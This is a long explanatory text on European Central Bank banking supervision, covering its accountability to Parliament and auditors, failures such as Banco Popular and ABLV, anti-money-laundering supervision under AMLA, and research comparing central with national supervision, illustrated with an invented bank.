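In the early years, the ECB refused to answer questions about particular banks. Later it began to explain how it would treat any bank in a similar situation. If a member asked why Tauern's requirement had not risen, the chair might describe how supervisors generally deal with overvalued property. The member would learn something about the method, but not whether the ECB had applied it to Tauern.

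The division of work between authorities was a more common obstacle to getting answers from the ECB than secrecy was. In Maricut-Akbik's data, the ECB said 95 times that the matter was somebody else's responsibility. It gave no answer for reasons of secrecy 24 times and a general answer about 30 times. Together, those two groups make up about 8% of all answers, and at most a fifth of the answers to questions about single banks.

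Banif shows why this can be frustrating. Portugal's central bank supervised Banif because it was a less significant bank, so the chair referred Melo to that central bank. But the ECB had approved a limit on Banif's access to central bank money shortly before the authorities declared that the bank was failing, and an ECB vice-president who had previously run Portugal's central bank had been involved. Melo could hardly tell whether the chair had no responsibility or was passing the question on to avoid it.

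The figures also probably understate the effect of secrecy. Members who expect no answer may not ask, and the ECB can respond at length without revealing the fact that matters. Whether a reply counts as an answer is also partly a matter of judgement. Maricut-Akbik found in 2018 that the ECB had answered more than 70% of the 706 questions in substance, but the later study of the same questions counted only 61% as explicit replies.

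Members can challenge the ECB on a single bank if somebody else reveals the facts. In the 2016 stress test, the ECB let Deutsche Bank count the proceeds of selling its stake in a Chinese bank, although the sale had not yet gone through. After the *Financial Times* reported this, members sent nine letters, some of which copied text from the article. In nine almost identical replies, the ECB said that completing the sale was a formality and that Deutsche Bank, unlike other banks supposedly in the same position, had asked for the exception. Many members remained unconvinced. Without the article, they would probably not have known what to ask.

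The ECB argues that secrecy makes supervision work. Danièle Nouy, its first chair of supervision, told a member of Parliament in 2017 that open dialogue with banks depends on their confidence that the supervisor will treat sensitive information appropriately. She also said that EU legislators had adopted the secrecy rules. An ECB official added that Parliament has confidential channels, and that questions about single banks are still useful because the ECB learns from them what worries members and can explain its general policy in reply.

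This defence is stronger for current information than for old. The ECB can compel Tauern to hand over documents, but it also benefits if the bank volunteers a problem that nobody has asked about. Tauern would be less likely to do that if its admission could appear in a published letter a month later, but it would have much less to fear from publication after ten years. The 2013 agreement provides for some disclosure after a bank has been wound up, but only of information that is no longer confidential. Maricut-Akbik recommends that Parliament and the ECB identify circumstances in which past supervisory decisions could become public.

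The confidential channels are only a partial substitute. Committee leaders who are convinced that the ECB handled a bank well cannot tell voters why, and those who still have doubts can't use what they have learned to build public pressure.

### The time the ECB changed course

Maricut-Akbik found only one clear case in which the ECB changed its conduct because of Parliament. In October 2017 the ECB published a draft on how much money banks should set aside for new bad loans, which was to apply from 1 January 2018. A bank that set aside less would have had to justify this to the ECB.

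Members objected that the ECB was creating new obligations for banks, which only legislators may do. They also thought that less than three months' notice was too short. Parliament's lawyers supported the legal objection, Parliament's president wrote to the ECB, and members from several political groups raised the matter at the November hearing. Nouy conceded that some of the wording could be clearer. The ECB revised the passage that seemed to put the burden of proof on banks, and postponed the start to 1 April.

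Members had advantages they lack in most disputes with the ECB. They agreed on what they wanted and had legal advice. The draft was a public document about all banks, so the ECB could not invoke secrecy. The dispute was over whether the ECB had exceeded its powers, which Parliament is better equipped to judge than whether one bank needs more capital.

Parliament defended its role as legislator by resisting a measure meant to make banks deal with bad loans sooner, so this may not have improved supervision.

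### What the auditors may see

Unlike Parliament, the European Court of Auditors has a professional staff that can spend months on one subject. But the ECB's Statute, which has the same legal rank as the EU treaties, limits the Court to examining the "operational efficiency of the management of the ECB". Independent outside auditors check the ECB's accounts.

The governments wrote this limit to protect the independence of monetary policy, as Amtenbrink and Markakis explain. The SSM Regulation applied the same limit to bank supervision when the ECB took it on. This left a gap in countries where the national audit office used to have wider rights to examine the national supervisor. The heads of the EU's audit offices warned about this gap in 2015.

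The ECB withheld bank files from the European Court of Auditors' 2016 audit because the two disagreed about what "operational efficiency" includes. The ECB interprets the term to mean that auditors may examine how it organises and staffs its supervision, but not its supervisory judgements.

The Statute's wording gives this reading some support, since it refers to management and not to policy. But it is hard to judge efficiency without looking at results. Suppose the ECB cuts the time for an inspection report on Tauern from 19 weeks to ten. Without opening a bank file, auditors can measure that change but can't tell whether the inspectors worked more efficiently or looked at fewer loans.

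In October 2019 the ECB and the European Court of Auditors agreed on a memorandum of understanding about the Court's access to information for its audits of banking supervision. It set out arrangements for sharing documents and protecting confidential ones. It did not widen the Court's mandate, which would require a treaty change. The Court has since examined how the ECB supervised credit risk at a sample of banks, and published the results in 2023.

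Auditors who can read the files make up for part of what Parliament can't see. They can compare what a team knew about a bank's loans with what it did about them, and publish the pattern across several banks without naming any. Members of Parliament can then question the chair about a public finding, as they did with the draft on bad loans, instead of relying on a newspaper leak.

But the Court can't answer a member who wants to know what went wrong at a particular bank. It also publishes such audits only every few years, often long after the decisions they cover. Its recommendations don't bind the ECB, and the supervisory teams were still short of staff after the Court gave its advice on the shortage.

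File access matters most where the ECB has been too lenient, because a bank can go to court over a capital requirement it thinks is too high but won't sue over one that is too low. Parliament is unlikely to hear of such leniency before the bank gets into trouble. The auditors could find it earlier if their sample happened to include that bank, but their mandate makes it easier for them to criticise how the team reached its decision than the decision itself.

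## Failing banks and money laundering, where the ECB's authority stops

The ECB can decide that a bank is failing, but it does not decide what happens to the bank afterwards. It has no rescue fund and cannot change national insolvency law or investigate crimes. Bank failures in 2017 and 2018 exposed all three limits within nine months.

### From the ECB's finding to resolution or insolvency

Suppose Tauern, the invented Austrian bank, loses most of its capital or faces a run by depositors. The Single Resolution Mechanism Regulation, a 2014 law, sets out the procedure:

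1. The ECB consults the Single Resolution Board (SRB) and decides whether Tauern is "failing or likely to fail". One ground is enough: the bank has broken the conditions of its licence badly enough to lose it, its debts exceed its assets, it can't pay what it owes on time, or it needs extraordinary public support. The ECB can also act if it expects one of the first three soon.
2. The SRB checks whether a private rescue or a supervisory measure could still prevent the failure in time.
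3. If not, the SRB decides whether resolution is in the public interest. It compares resolution with ordinary insolvency and asks which would better protect payments, depositors, taxpayers and financial stability.
4. If resolution passes this test, the SRB draws up a scheme. It can sell the bank, split it up, or make shareholders and creditors absorb the losses. The scheme takes effect unless the European Commission or the Council objects within 24 hours.
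5. If resolution fails the test, Austrian authorities deal with Tauern under Austrian insolvency law.

The SRB can tell the ECB that it intends to make the finding itself, and may do so if the ECB does not act within three days. This guards against a supervisor's reluctance to admit that one of its banks has failed.

The Commission takes part because, under old EU case law, an agency such as the SRB may not make broad policy choices alone. An institution named in the treaties has to endorse them. In June 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission's endorsement gives a scheme its legal force, and that investors must challenge the endorsement rather than the scheme itself.

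The procedure is seldom needed for large banks. According to the ECB, no significant bank was failing or likely to fail in 2025. National supervisors manage the crises of smaller banks, and that year they sent the ECB 11 formal warnings of deteriorating finances at these banks.

| | Banco Popular | Two Veneto banks | ABLV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets (€ billion) | 147 | About 60 | 3.6 |
| ECB's finding | 6 June 2017 | 23 June 2017 | 23 February 2018 |
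| Immediate cause | Run by depositors | Lack of capital | Run after a US announcement |
| SRB's decision | Resolution | National insolvency | National insolvency |
| Buyer and price | Santander, €1 | Intesa Sanpaolo, €1 for the sound parts | None |
| State support | None | €4.8 billion in cash and up to €12 billion in guarantees | None |

### Banco Popular: a sale overnight

Banco Popular was Spain's sixth-largest bank and had a large stock of bad property loans. In the 2016 stress test, its CET1 ratio stayed at about 7% even in the severe downturn scenario. But in spring 2017 depositors lost confidence and withdrew billions. The Bank of Spain began emergency lending on 5 June, which kept Popular open for only about two days.

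The ECB declared the bank failing on the evening of 6 June because it would soon be unable to pay its debts. Overnight, the SRB wiped out the shareholders and the holders of about €2 billion of subordinated bonds, and sold the bank to Santander for €1. The Commission endorsed the scheme early on 7 June, and the branches opened as usual. Santander raised about €7 billion from its own shareholders to absorb the purchase.

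The price was very low for a bank with €147 billion of assets, but nobody knew what the bank was worth. A hurried valuation for the SRB gave a best estimate of minus €2 billion, within a range from minus €8.2 billion to plus €1.3 billion. Former investors sued for years, arguing that the authorities had destroyed a solvent bank. Under the law, however, a bank that runs out of cash counts as failing even if it is solvent.

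The European authorities managed this without public money because Santander wanted the bank and made the only binding offer. Without that offer, the SRB would have had to use its resolution fund to keep open a bank that was losing deposits. The fund held about €17 billion at the time and is now several times larger.

### The Veneto banks: national law and national money

Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca were both among the nine Italian banks with capital shortfalls in the ECB's 2014 review. A private Italian rescue fund later put about €3.5 billion into them and lost it. The ECB asked the two banks for more capital, but they could not raise it. On 23 June 2017, more than two and a half years after the review, the ECB declared both banks failing.

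The SRB decided the same day that resolution was not in the public interest, because the two banks provided no critical functions and their failure was unlikely to do significant harm to financial stability. Two days later the Italian government passed an emergency decree to wind them up. Intesa Sanpaolo took the sound loans, the deposits and the branches. The state gave Intesa about €4.8 billion in cash and guaranteed up to €12 billion more. The Commission approved this support as state aid.

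So the SRB found that the failures mattered too little to justify resolution, while the Italian government argued that they mattered enough to the region's economy to justify billions of euros of public money. The two positions are legally compatible, since the SRB was considering the financial system and Italy was considering borrowers and firms in Veneto. They were also convenient, because in resolution senior bondholders would probably have had to bear losses before the state could pay, and Italian households owned many of those bonds. Under national insolvency law, only shareholders and subordinated bondholders had to contribute.

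The ECB's role was to declare the two Italian banks failing, which it did, though it could arguably have done so sooner. It had no influence over who paid. The failures increased Italy's public debt even though the banks were under common supervision. The EU's 2026 reform of its crisis rules is meant to make resolution possible for more banks of this size.

### ABLV: failing in one law, solvent in another

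ABLV was small, but the ECB supervised it because it was one of Latvia's three largest banks. Much of its business was with customers from Russia and other former Soviet countries. On 13 February 2018 the US Treasury's financial crime unit accused it of institutionalised money laundering, including transactions linked to North Korea's weapons programme, and proposed to bar it from the American banking system. A bank that could not make dollar payments was of little use to these customers, who withdrew about €600 million within days.

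The ECB had no power to freeze payments itself, so it instructed the Latvian supervisor to do so under Latvian law. On 23 February it found both ABLV and its Luxembourg subsidiary failing or likely to fail, because they could not withstand further withdrawals. The SRB decided against resolution for both.

The Latvian parent's shareholders then voted to wind it up themselves. In Luxembourg, the national supervisor asked a court to liquidate the subsidiary. The court refused on 9 March because the subsidiary did not meet Luxembourg's conditions for liquidation, which were narrower than the EU test. Instead, it suspended the subsidiary's payments and put administrators in charge. A court finally ordered the subsidiary's liquidation in July 2019, after attempts to sell it.

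For over a year, the subsidiary was failing under EU law but could not be closed under national law. In 2019, the EU amended its rules to require states to wind up a failing bank in an orderly way if the SRB decides against resolution. Each state still does this under its own insolvency law.

The failure of Sberbank Europe, the Austrian-based arm of a Russian state bank, went more smoothly. Depositors withdrew their money when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and within days the ECB declared that the bank was failing. The SRB put the Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries into resolution and sold each to a local bank by 1 March, while the Austrian parent went into national proceedings. The SRB could act across borders because it found that resolution was in the public interest and had buyers for both subsidiaries.

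### Why money-laundering checks stayed national

The ECB was responsible for ABLV's soundness, but not for policing money laundering, the failing that destroyed the bank. The treaty clause behind the SSM covers only prudential supervision. Governments also had practical reasons to keep anti-money-laundering work national. It depends on the police, prosecutors and the national units that receive reports of suspicious payments, and it covers casinos, lawyers and estate agents as well as banks. In 2013 the EU rules on money laundering were still a directive, which each country had to put into its own law.

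But a prudential supervisor needs the information these authorities hold. Buch (2026), in *AMLA and ECB Banking Supervision*, observes that money laundering often points to deeper weaknesses in a bank's governance and controls, which the ECB supervises. According to the ECB's *Anti-money laundering* page, supervisors consider money laundering concerns when they assess new managers and owners, in the yearly supervisory review, and before imposing penalties or withdrawing a licence. For this they rely mainly on information from the national authorities.

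Those authorities had not stopped the business at ABLV. The Latvian supervisor had fined the bank about €3.2 million in 2016 for weak controls, a small sum for a bank that depended on risky foreign customers. Danièle Nouy, then chair of the Supervisory Board, told the European Parliament that it was embarrassing to depend on the American authorities.

A similar case followed in Malta a month later. American police arrested the owner of Pilatus Bank, a small private bank, on charges of evading sanctions on Iran. Maltese authorities froze the bank's operations, and the ECB withdrew its licence in November 2018 after the Maltese supervisor proposed it. A jury convicted the owner in 2020, but the judge threw out the case after prosecutors admitted they had failed to hand over evidence to the defence.

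That outcome does not clear the Maltese authorities. Malta's anti-money-laundering unit found serious failings at Pilatus in 2016 but then closed the case without a penalty. In July 2018 the European Banking Authority (EBA) concluded that the unit had broken EU law. The ECB could withdraw Pilatus's licence, but it did not supervise a bank this small day to day, and it could not make the Maltese unit reopen its investigation.

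The Jacques Delors Centre's *Follow the money* cites ABLV and Denmark's Danske Bank as evidence that the EU's system was not working. Danske Bank's Estonian branch handled around €200 billion of largely suspicious payments. Denmark is outside the SSM, so the ECB did not supervise the bank. The EBA investigated the Danish and Estonian supervisors, but in 2019 its board rejected a proposal to find that they had broken EU law. National supervisors hold the votes on that board, and they were evidently reluctant to condemn their peers.

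After 2018 the ECB created a central contact point for money-laundering questions, and in 2019 it agreed terms for exchanging information with around 50 national authorities. In 2025 it sat as an observer in 66 colleges where these authorities discuss significant banks. An EBA review of all 40 national authorities found that they had also made significant progress over six years. These steps make it less likely that the ECB learns about a problem from US authorities, but each national authority still decides whether to act on money laundering.

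### A second supervisor in Frankfurt

The EU went further in 2024 with *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620*, which created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) and put its seat in Frankfurt, where the ECB is also based. AMLA will supervise some high-risk financial firms directly and oversee the national authorities that supervise the rest.

AMLA's design borrows heavily from the SSM. According to eucrim's *Tasks, Powers and Structures of AMLA*, each firm under direct supervision gets a joint supervisory team of staff from AMLA and the national supervisors, coordinated by an AMLA employee. AMLA can demand documents and impose fines. The ECB has passed on lessons from its own early years. Like the ECB, AMLA will depend on national supervisors for staff.

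The ECB supervises banks mainly because they are large, whereas AMLA will choose firms by risk from among those that operate in at least six EU countries. These can include payment and crypto firms as well as banks. Jones Day's *Direct Supervisory Powers of the New European Anti-Money Laundering Authority* (2025) puts the first group at 40 firms. National supervisors collect and check the data, and AMLA assesses the risks and chooses the firms (AMLA, 2026). When a firm moves to AMLA, the national supervisor has to hand over the firm's full supervisory history.

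| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | AMLA publishes the template for identifying eligible firms |
| July 2026 | AMLA publishes its rules on selection and handover, which the Commission still has to adopt |
| 1 July 2027 | Selection of the first firms begins |
| 10 July 2027 | A directly applicable EU rulebook on money laundering takes effect |
| 1 January 2028 | Direct supervision begins |

The new rulebook matters as much as the new supervisor. International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) attributes the old system's failure to the different rules that 27 countries had developed under the directives. Under the new rulebook, AMLA's teams will largely avoid the differing national laws that the ECB has to apply.

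AMLA still has to hire most of its staff. It had 160 employees when its chair, Bruna Szego, spoke at a 2026 conference reported by ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists. It aimed to have 232 by the end of that year and 432 by December 2027, just before direct supervision starts.

The selection rules would probably have missed the banks whose failures led to AMLA's creation. Pilatus was far too small and local, and ABLV had banks in only two EU countries. AMLA has a reserve power for such cases. If a firm persistently breaks the rules and the national supervisor does not follow AMLA's recommendations, AMLA can ask the Commission for permission to supervise the firm directly. A national supervisor can also ask AMLA to take over supervision of a firm. The reserve power would have been useful in Malta only if AMLA had known what the Maltese inspectors had found.

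Even at the 40 selected firms, AMLA will supervise only their controls against money laundering. It cannot prosecute money launderers, because it has no power to enforce criminal law.

### Orders to shrink in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine, several banks under ECB supervision still owned profitable subsidiaries in Russia. The two largest belonged to Austria's Raiffeisen Bank International and Italy's UniCredit. EU sanctions did not require the banks to leave Russia, and enforcing sanctions is not the ECB's job. The ECB could act only because their Russian business threatened the banks themselves, for example through confiscation or American penalties.

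For two years the ECB pressed the banks to reduce their Russian business, and in spring 2024 it began imposing binding requirements. Raiffeisen announced that it would have to sharply reduce international payments out of Russia and, by 2026, cut its Russian subsidiary's customer loans by up to 65% from their late-2023 level.

UniCredit received its order in April 2024 and asked the EU's General Court to annul it. The bank said it was already reducing its business in Russia, but argued that parts of the order went beyond the ECB's legal powers and that it needed certainty about its obligations. In November 2024 the court refused to suspend the order, so UniCredit had to comply while the case continued.

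The ECB can give orders to a parent bank in Vienna or Milan, but Russian authorities decide whether the parent may sell its Russian subsidiary. In September 2024 a Russian court barred Raiffeisen from transferring the shares in its Russian bank. In January 2025 another court ordered the subsidiary to pay about €2 billion in a dispute between a Russian investor and the Austrian builder Strabag. These rulings support the ECB's judgement that the business was dangerous, and they show why cutting loans was a more realistic demand than a quick exit.

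### Mergers the ECB approved and governments opposed

A bank that operates across the euro area could spread its risks over many economies, which would weaken the link between banks and governments. The ECB must approve the purchase of a large stake in a bank, and can object only on grounds such as the buyer's finances, managers or reputation. A minister's worry about jobs is not a valid ground for blocking a sound merger, but the ECB can't stop the minister from using other powers against it.

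In late 2024 UniCredit made a €10 billion bid for Banco BPM, another Italian bank. The ECB approved it in March 2025. The Italian government then imposed conditions on lending, liquidity and asset sales under its "golden power", a law that lets it restrict takeovers in strategic sectors. It also set a deadline for UniCredit to end most of its remaining business in Russia, while UniCredit was disputing the ECB's order on the same business. Global Finance's *Germany Approves UniCredit Stake In Commerzbank* reported that the bid stalled because of the government's conditions.

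The Commission cleared the deal under EU competition law on condition that UniCredit met its commitments, according to *Commission approves UniCredit's acquisition of Banco BPM, subject to conditions*. It also refused to refer the case to the Italian competition authority. UniCredit still withdrew in July 2025. Two EU authorities had cleared the merger, but neither could remove the conditions Italy had imposed in time.

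The ECB had not opposed BBVA's bid for its rival Sabadell, but the Spanish government required BBVA to keep Sabadell as a separate company for at least three years if the bid succeeded. That would have delayed many of the savings from a merger. The bid failed in October 2025 because shareholders tendered only about a quarter of Sabadell's shares, so the price may have mattered more than the government's condition.

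UniCredit's pursuit of Commerzbank, Germany's second-largest private bank, is a stronger test because it crosses a border. In September 2024 Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the purchase of a large stake "an unfriendly attack", according to a Euronext timeline. The ECB approved a larger stake in March 2025, and UniCredit made a full bid a year later. In June 2026 the German government, which owned around 12% of Commerzbank, refused to sell its shares. Xinhua's *German government rejects Italian bank's takeover offer for Commerzbank* (2026) reports that the government said the price was too low and that the bank mattered for jobs and for lending to smaller German companies.

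The ECB could not refuse on any of these grounds. According to an internal document described in Reuters' *ECB leaning towards approving UniCredit's Commerzbank bid, document shows*, there were "no grounds to object", though the integration was expected to be "challenging and long-lasting". German supervisors wanted UniCredit to plan how to win support inside Commerzbank and to strengthen its internal checks. So the national view reached the ECB through the supervisors, but as demands about how to carry out the takeover.

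By September, UniCredit was close to controlling Commerzbank, and the German government was seeking guarantees from UniCredit, according to Euronews' *Germany seeks UniCredit guarantees over Commerzbank takeover* (2026). On 15 October UniCredit announced that the ECB had allowed it to raise its stake above 30%, with no upper limit. It expected to complete the remaining regulatory steps around the end of the year and then hold about half of the voting rights, trend.at's *UniCredit* (2026) reported. Because deposit insurance is still national, Germany will have reason to want Commerzbank's capital and cash to stay in the country even after the takeover.

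## What changed when supervision moved from national to European hands

Governments moved supervision of large banks to the ECB partly because they expected it to be stricter than national supervisors. It was stricter in Germany, where the evidence is most detailed. But after the move, the large German banks' risk models became slightly worse at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones, and some risky lending shifted to smaller banks that had stayed under national supervision. Economic models of central supervision help explain why a stricter supervisor might also know less about the banks it supervises.

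### Why a stricter supervisor may learn less

If Tauern, the invented Austrian bank, fails, its customers in Slovakia and Croatia suffer too, but the Austrian supervisor answers only to Austrians. A central supervisor takes the losses in all three countries into account. However, it depends on Austrian staff to find out what Tauern's loans are worth.

*Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models this arrangement. A bank chooses how much risk to take, and it takes more when it has less capital, because others bear most of the loss. The national supervisor chooses how closely to inspect the bank. If it finds the bank too risky, it can intervene to make the bank safer, but intervening has a downside, such as damage to the supervisor's reputation or the loss of a national champion. Under central supervision, the national supervisor still inspects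 the bank and reports truthfully, but the central supervisor decides whether to intervene.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A country has three kinds of banks, and its supervisor can't tell them apart without inspecting them. The amounts are in € million per bank.

| Condition | Share of banks | Loss avoided at home | Loss avoided abroad | Cost of stepping in | Net gain for the country | Net gain for everyone |
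|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very risky | 30% | 100 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 110 |
| Moderately risky | 30% | 20 | 30 | 40 | −20 | 10 |
| Sound | 40% | 0 | 0 | 40 | −40 | −40 |

Let *e* be the share of banks whose condition the supervisor discovers, and suppose inspections cost 15*e*² per bank on average. Each discovery therefore costs more than the last.

If the national supervisor makes the decisions, it steps in only at very risky banks. Its average gain is 0.3 × 60 × *e* = 18*e*. It maximises 18*e* − 15*e*², which gives *e* = 18/30, so it learns the condition of 60% of banks.

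If the centre makes the decisions, it also steps in at moderately risky banks, because it counts the losses abroad. The national supervisor now sees finding such a bank as a loss of 20 for its country. The average gain from looking falls to 0.3 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 12, and *e* falls to 12/30, or 40%.

Central supervision can leave everyone worse off. National supervision produces a total gain of 0.6 × 0.3 × 110 = 19.8, less 5.4 for inspections, which leaves 14.4. Central supervision produces 0.4 × (0.3 × 110 + 0.3 × 10) = 14.4, less 2.4 for inspections, which leaves 12. The central supervisor has the better rule, but applies it to fewer banks and misses more of the very risky ones.

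So far the example has assumed that banks don't react to a tougher standard. In the model, some banks that barely met the old standard give up and take more risk, which gives the national supervisor more reason to inspect. If half of the moderately risky banks became very risky, the supervisor's average gain from inspecting would be 0.45 × 60 − 0.15 × 20 = 24, and it would inspect until it knew the condition of 80% of banks. Carletti and colleagues show that this second effect outweighs the first if the two supervisors differ only a little in how reluctant they are to step in, and that the banking system then becomes safer. If they differ a lot, the national supervisor may stop inspecting altogether.

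The model assumes the centre has no staff of its own, which is too pessimistic for the SSM. In Repullo (2017), *Hierarchical Bank Supervision*, both supervisors gather information and the centre decides whether to close the bank. The national supervisor can gather information more easily but is more reluctant to close the bank. National supervision works best when this reluctance is weak and information is hard for the centre to get, and central supervision works best in the opposite case. A joint system is best in between, especially when banks are risky or barely profitable, because a second supervisor is then worth the extra effort. Repullo argues that this fits the division of work in the SSM because large banks have more influence over national supervisors and can be understood with less local knowledge.

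Repullo finds, surprisingly, that limiting the size of the central supervisor can improve supervision. Each supervisor does less when the other does more, so a smaller centre leads the national supervisor, whose work costs less, to do more. There was little sign of this in the SSM's early years, when the ECB was short of staff and national supervisors also contributed too few people to the teams.

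Banks may also hide more from a strict inspector than from a lenient one. *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union* (Colliard, 2020) models a bank that can spend money to make inspections less informative, for example by becoming more complex or by lobbying, and that spends more if it expects a strict inspector. The best arrangement can then be a mixture of central and national inspections, even though the central supervisor would always make the better decision once it knew the facts.

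Colliard's model also casts doubt on the tests that decide which banks the ECB supervises. Losses abroad are the main reason for central supervision, but for a larger bank both its benefits and its drawbacks are greater. Riskiness is also an unclear guide, because even a lenient national supervisor will close a hopeless bank. Central supervision adds most for banks weak enough that the central supervisor would close them but the national supervisor would not.

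The tests are also based on existing foreign lending. Foreign lenders may be avoiding a bank because they don't trust its national supervisor, yet under the tests their absence suggests that national supervision is enough. If the ECB took over, they might lend more, and their exposure would then justify the takeover. A country can therefore remain stuck with too little central supervision and too little cross-border banking.

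### Stricter about the same borrower

The first good evidence that central supervisors are stricter came from the United States, where state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the two at the same bank under the same rules. The law fixes the timing, so federal supervisors can't choose to examine a bank when it is in trouble.

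Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, according to the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*. State supervisors partly offset this by raising ratings more often. An earlier version by Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors, and that more banks failed in states with lenient supervision. Federal and state supervisors took turns examining the same banks, which makes the evidence of a difference in strictness strong. The evidence that leniency led to failures is weaker, because a bad local economy could both make banks fail and make state supervisors reluctant to act.

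Supervisors in the SSM don't take turns supervising the same bank, so researchers have to compare banks that moved to the ECB with banks that didn't. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) makes this comparison using the German credit register, which records banks' loans to individual firms. It covers the 43 German banks that used internal models. The ECB took over supervision of 29, and the other 14 stayed with the German authorities.

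Many German firms borrow from banks in both groups. If such a firm gets into difficulty, both of its banks should consider it riskier. If only the bank that moved to ECB supervision raises the firm's risk weight, the firm's condition can't be the reason. The study made this comparison for each firm in each quarter between 2008 and 2017.

After the move, risk weights at ECB-supervised banks rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to the weights that banks still under national supervision gave loans to the same firm. The average weight at the ECB-supervised banks had been about 47%, so a rise to 54% means about 15% more capital for the same loan. Loan losses did not change relative to the other banks, so the ECB-supervised banks were holding more capital for the same risk.

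Before the move, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks did for the same firm, even though the larger banks lost more on those loans. The difference disappeared under the ECB, which suggests that the ECB removed an advantage large banks had enjoyed rather than being arbitrarily harsh on them.

The study also offers evidence on whether mixed teams matter when most of their members come from the bank's home country. Among banks of similar size and complexity, risk weights rose by 2.2 percentage points more at those with subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area, whose teams included more foreign supervisors. But the share of domestic supervisors differed by only about 3% between the two groups. The effect is large for such a small difference, so something else about these banks may have contributed.

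The main weakness of the German comparison is that the banks that moved were much larger, with average assets of €205 billion against €24 billion for those that stayed. Any other change that affected large banks at the time could look like an effect of the ECB. Haselmann and colleagues still found the effect when they looked only at banks with less than €50 billion of assets, and when they left out the period around the 2014 balance-sheet review. They found no effect when they took only banks that had stayed under national supervision and compared those above €15 billion of assets with those below. These checks make it likely that the change of supervisor was responsible.

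They had no such detailed data for other countries, so they used published accounts from across the euro area. The ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets rose by 3.2 percentage points more at banks whose supervisory teams had many ECB and foreign members. This is weaker evidence, because this ratio also rises if a bank makes riskier loans.

### Less accurate risk models

The German study also tested how well the banks' models ranked borrowers by risk. A score of 1 means the model ranked all the borrowers who later defaulted as the riskiest, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

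| Banks | Score before the move | Score after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Larger banks that moved to the ECB | 0.634 | 0.614 |
| Banks that stayed with the German supervisors | 0.518 | 0.585 |

The larger banks' models became worse at ranking the safer borrowers. Their estimates of default risk also became more alike, with the spread falling by 6% relative to the other banks. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the ECB treats banks more equally but knows less about them, which is close to what Carletti and colleagues feared.

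This evidence is less direct than the evidence on strictness, because the score measures the banks' models and not the supervisors' knowledge. If a well-informed supervisor told all banks to be more cautious about borrowers who seemed very safe, the banks' estimates would also move closer together. The fall of 0.02 is small, and the larger banks' models remained more accurate than the smaller banks' models. The comparison with the smaller banks is more worrying, because their models improved considerably over the same period.

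American research supports the idea that distance weakens supervision. Repullo cites a study that found banks became riskier after a US bank regulator closed field offices, even though the greater distance should have made it harder for them to influence their supervisors.

### Where the lending went

A bank that must hold more capital against a type of loan has a reason to make fewer such loans. In Germany, banks that moved to ECB supervision cut their lending to the same firm by about 10% relative to banks that stayed under national supervision, and by about 15% for the riskiest quarter of firms. Total lending did not fall much, because the nationally supervised banks lent more. Those banks also ended up with almost all of the risky corporate bonds that German banks held.

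Some firms could not easily switch banks. Firms that had borrowed only from banks that moved to the ECB ended up with 8–10% less debt, 4–5% lower sales and 2.5% fewer employees than firms that had borrowed only from the other banks. This comparison between two groups of firms doesn't show that Germany as a whole lost jobs, because customers of the expanding banks may have gained what the others lost.

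The shift could make the financial system safer, because authorities can handle a small bank's failure more easily than a large one's. But the risky loans moved to banks with less accurate models and a more lenient supervisor. And many small banks could get into trouble in the same recession.

The largest study, *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019), comb
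ined the credit registers of 15 European countries from June 2012 to December 2017, with more than 280 million observations. It compared banks that moved to ECB supervision with banks that didn't. Two of the countries, Romania and the Czech Republic, were outside the euro area and kept their national supervisors, so they served as a check on the method.

Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking*, set out the test as an equation. In simplified form, it is:

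lending = δ × *S* + θ × *H* + λ × (*H* × *S*) + other factors

*S* is 1 if the ECB supervises the bank and 0 otherwise. *H* measures the borrower's risk. The most important number is λ, the extra effect of ECB supervision on lending to risky firms. Suppose *H* is 1 for risky firms and 0 for safe ones, δ is +10% and λ is −18%. ECB supervision would then raise lending to safe firms by 10% (δ) and reduce lending to risky ones by 8% (δ + λ).

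The results followed this pattern. Under ECB supervision, banks in countries hit hard by the debt crisis cut lending by around 8% to firms whose credit quality was one standard deviation worse, compared with around 5% in other countries. Lending to firms with no overdue loans rose by 11–15%.

This suggests that ECB supervision made banks less likely to keep lending to firms that couldn't repay. A bank with little capital may do this to avoid recording a loss. The firm survives a little longer, and healthier firms get less credit. A strict supervisor can make the bank recognise the loss and stop lending to the firm. ECB supervision also offset the extra lending to very risky firms that looser monetary policy encouraged, without holding back lending to more productive firms.

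The study has more data than any other, but its 13 euro area countries don't include Greece or Cyprus, where the banking crises were among the worst. Because the data are confidential, Altavilla and colleagues couldn't publish results for single countries or banks, and outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis. Three of the four researchers also worked at the ECB, which had an interest in the result.

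*The unintended consequences of the launch of the single supervisory mechanism* (Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes, 2017) is less favourable about the launch itself. It found that significant banks cut lending more than less significant ones did, to shrink their balance sheets and improve their capital ratios. The banks had good reason to do this before the ECB examined their balance sheets, so the study mostly measures how they prepared for a one-off test. They may behave differently under ordinary ECB supervision. The comparison group is also imperfect, because many less significant banks serve mainly households and small local firms.

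Both findings can be right. Banks may have cut lending to pass the test and later, with stronger balance sheets, lent more to healthy firms. Even so, the change made it harder for firms to get loans in 2014.

### Why national supervisors had been lenient

Which banks gain most from a central supervisor depends partly on why national supervisors were lenient earlier. They may have protected weak banks to avoid damage to the local economy, or favoured powerful banks, perhaps because those banks could lobby them or offer them jobs.

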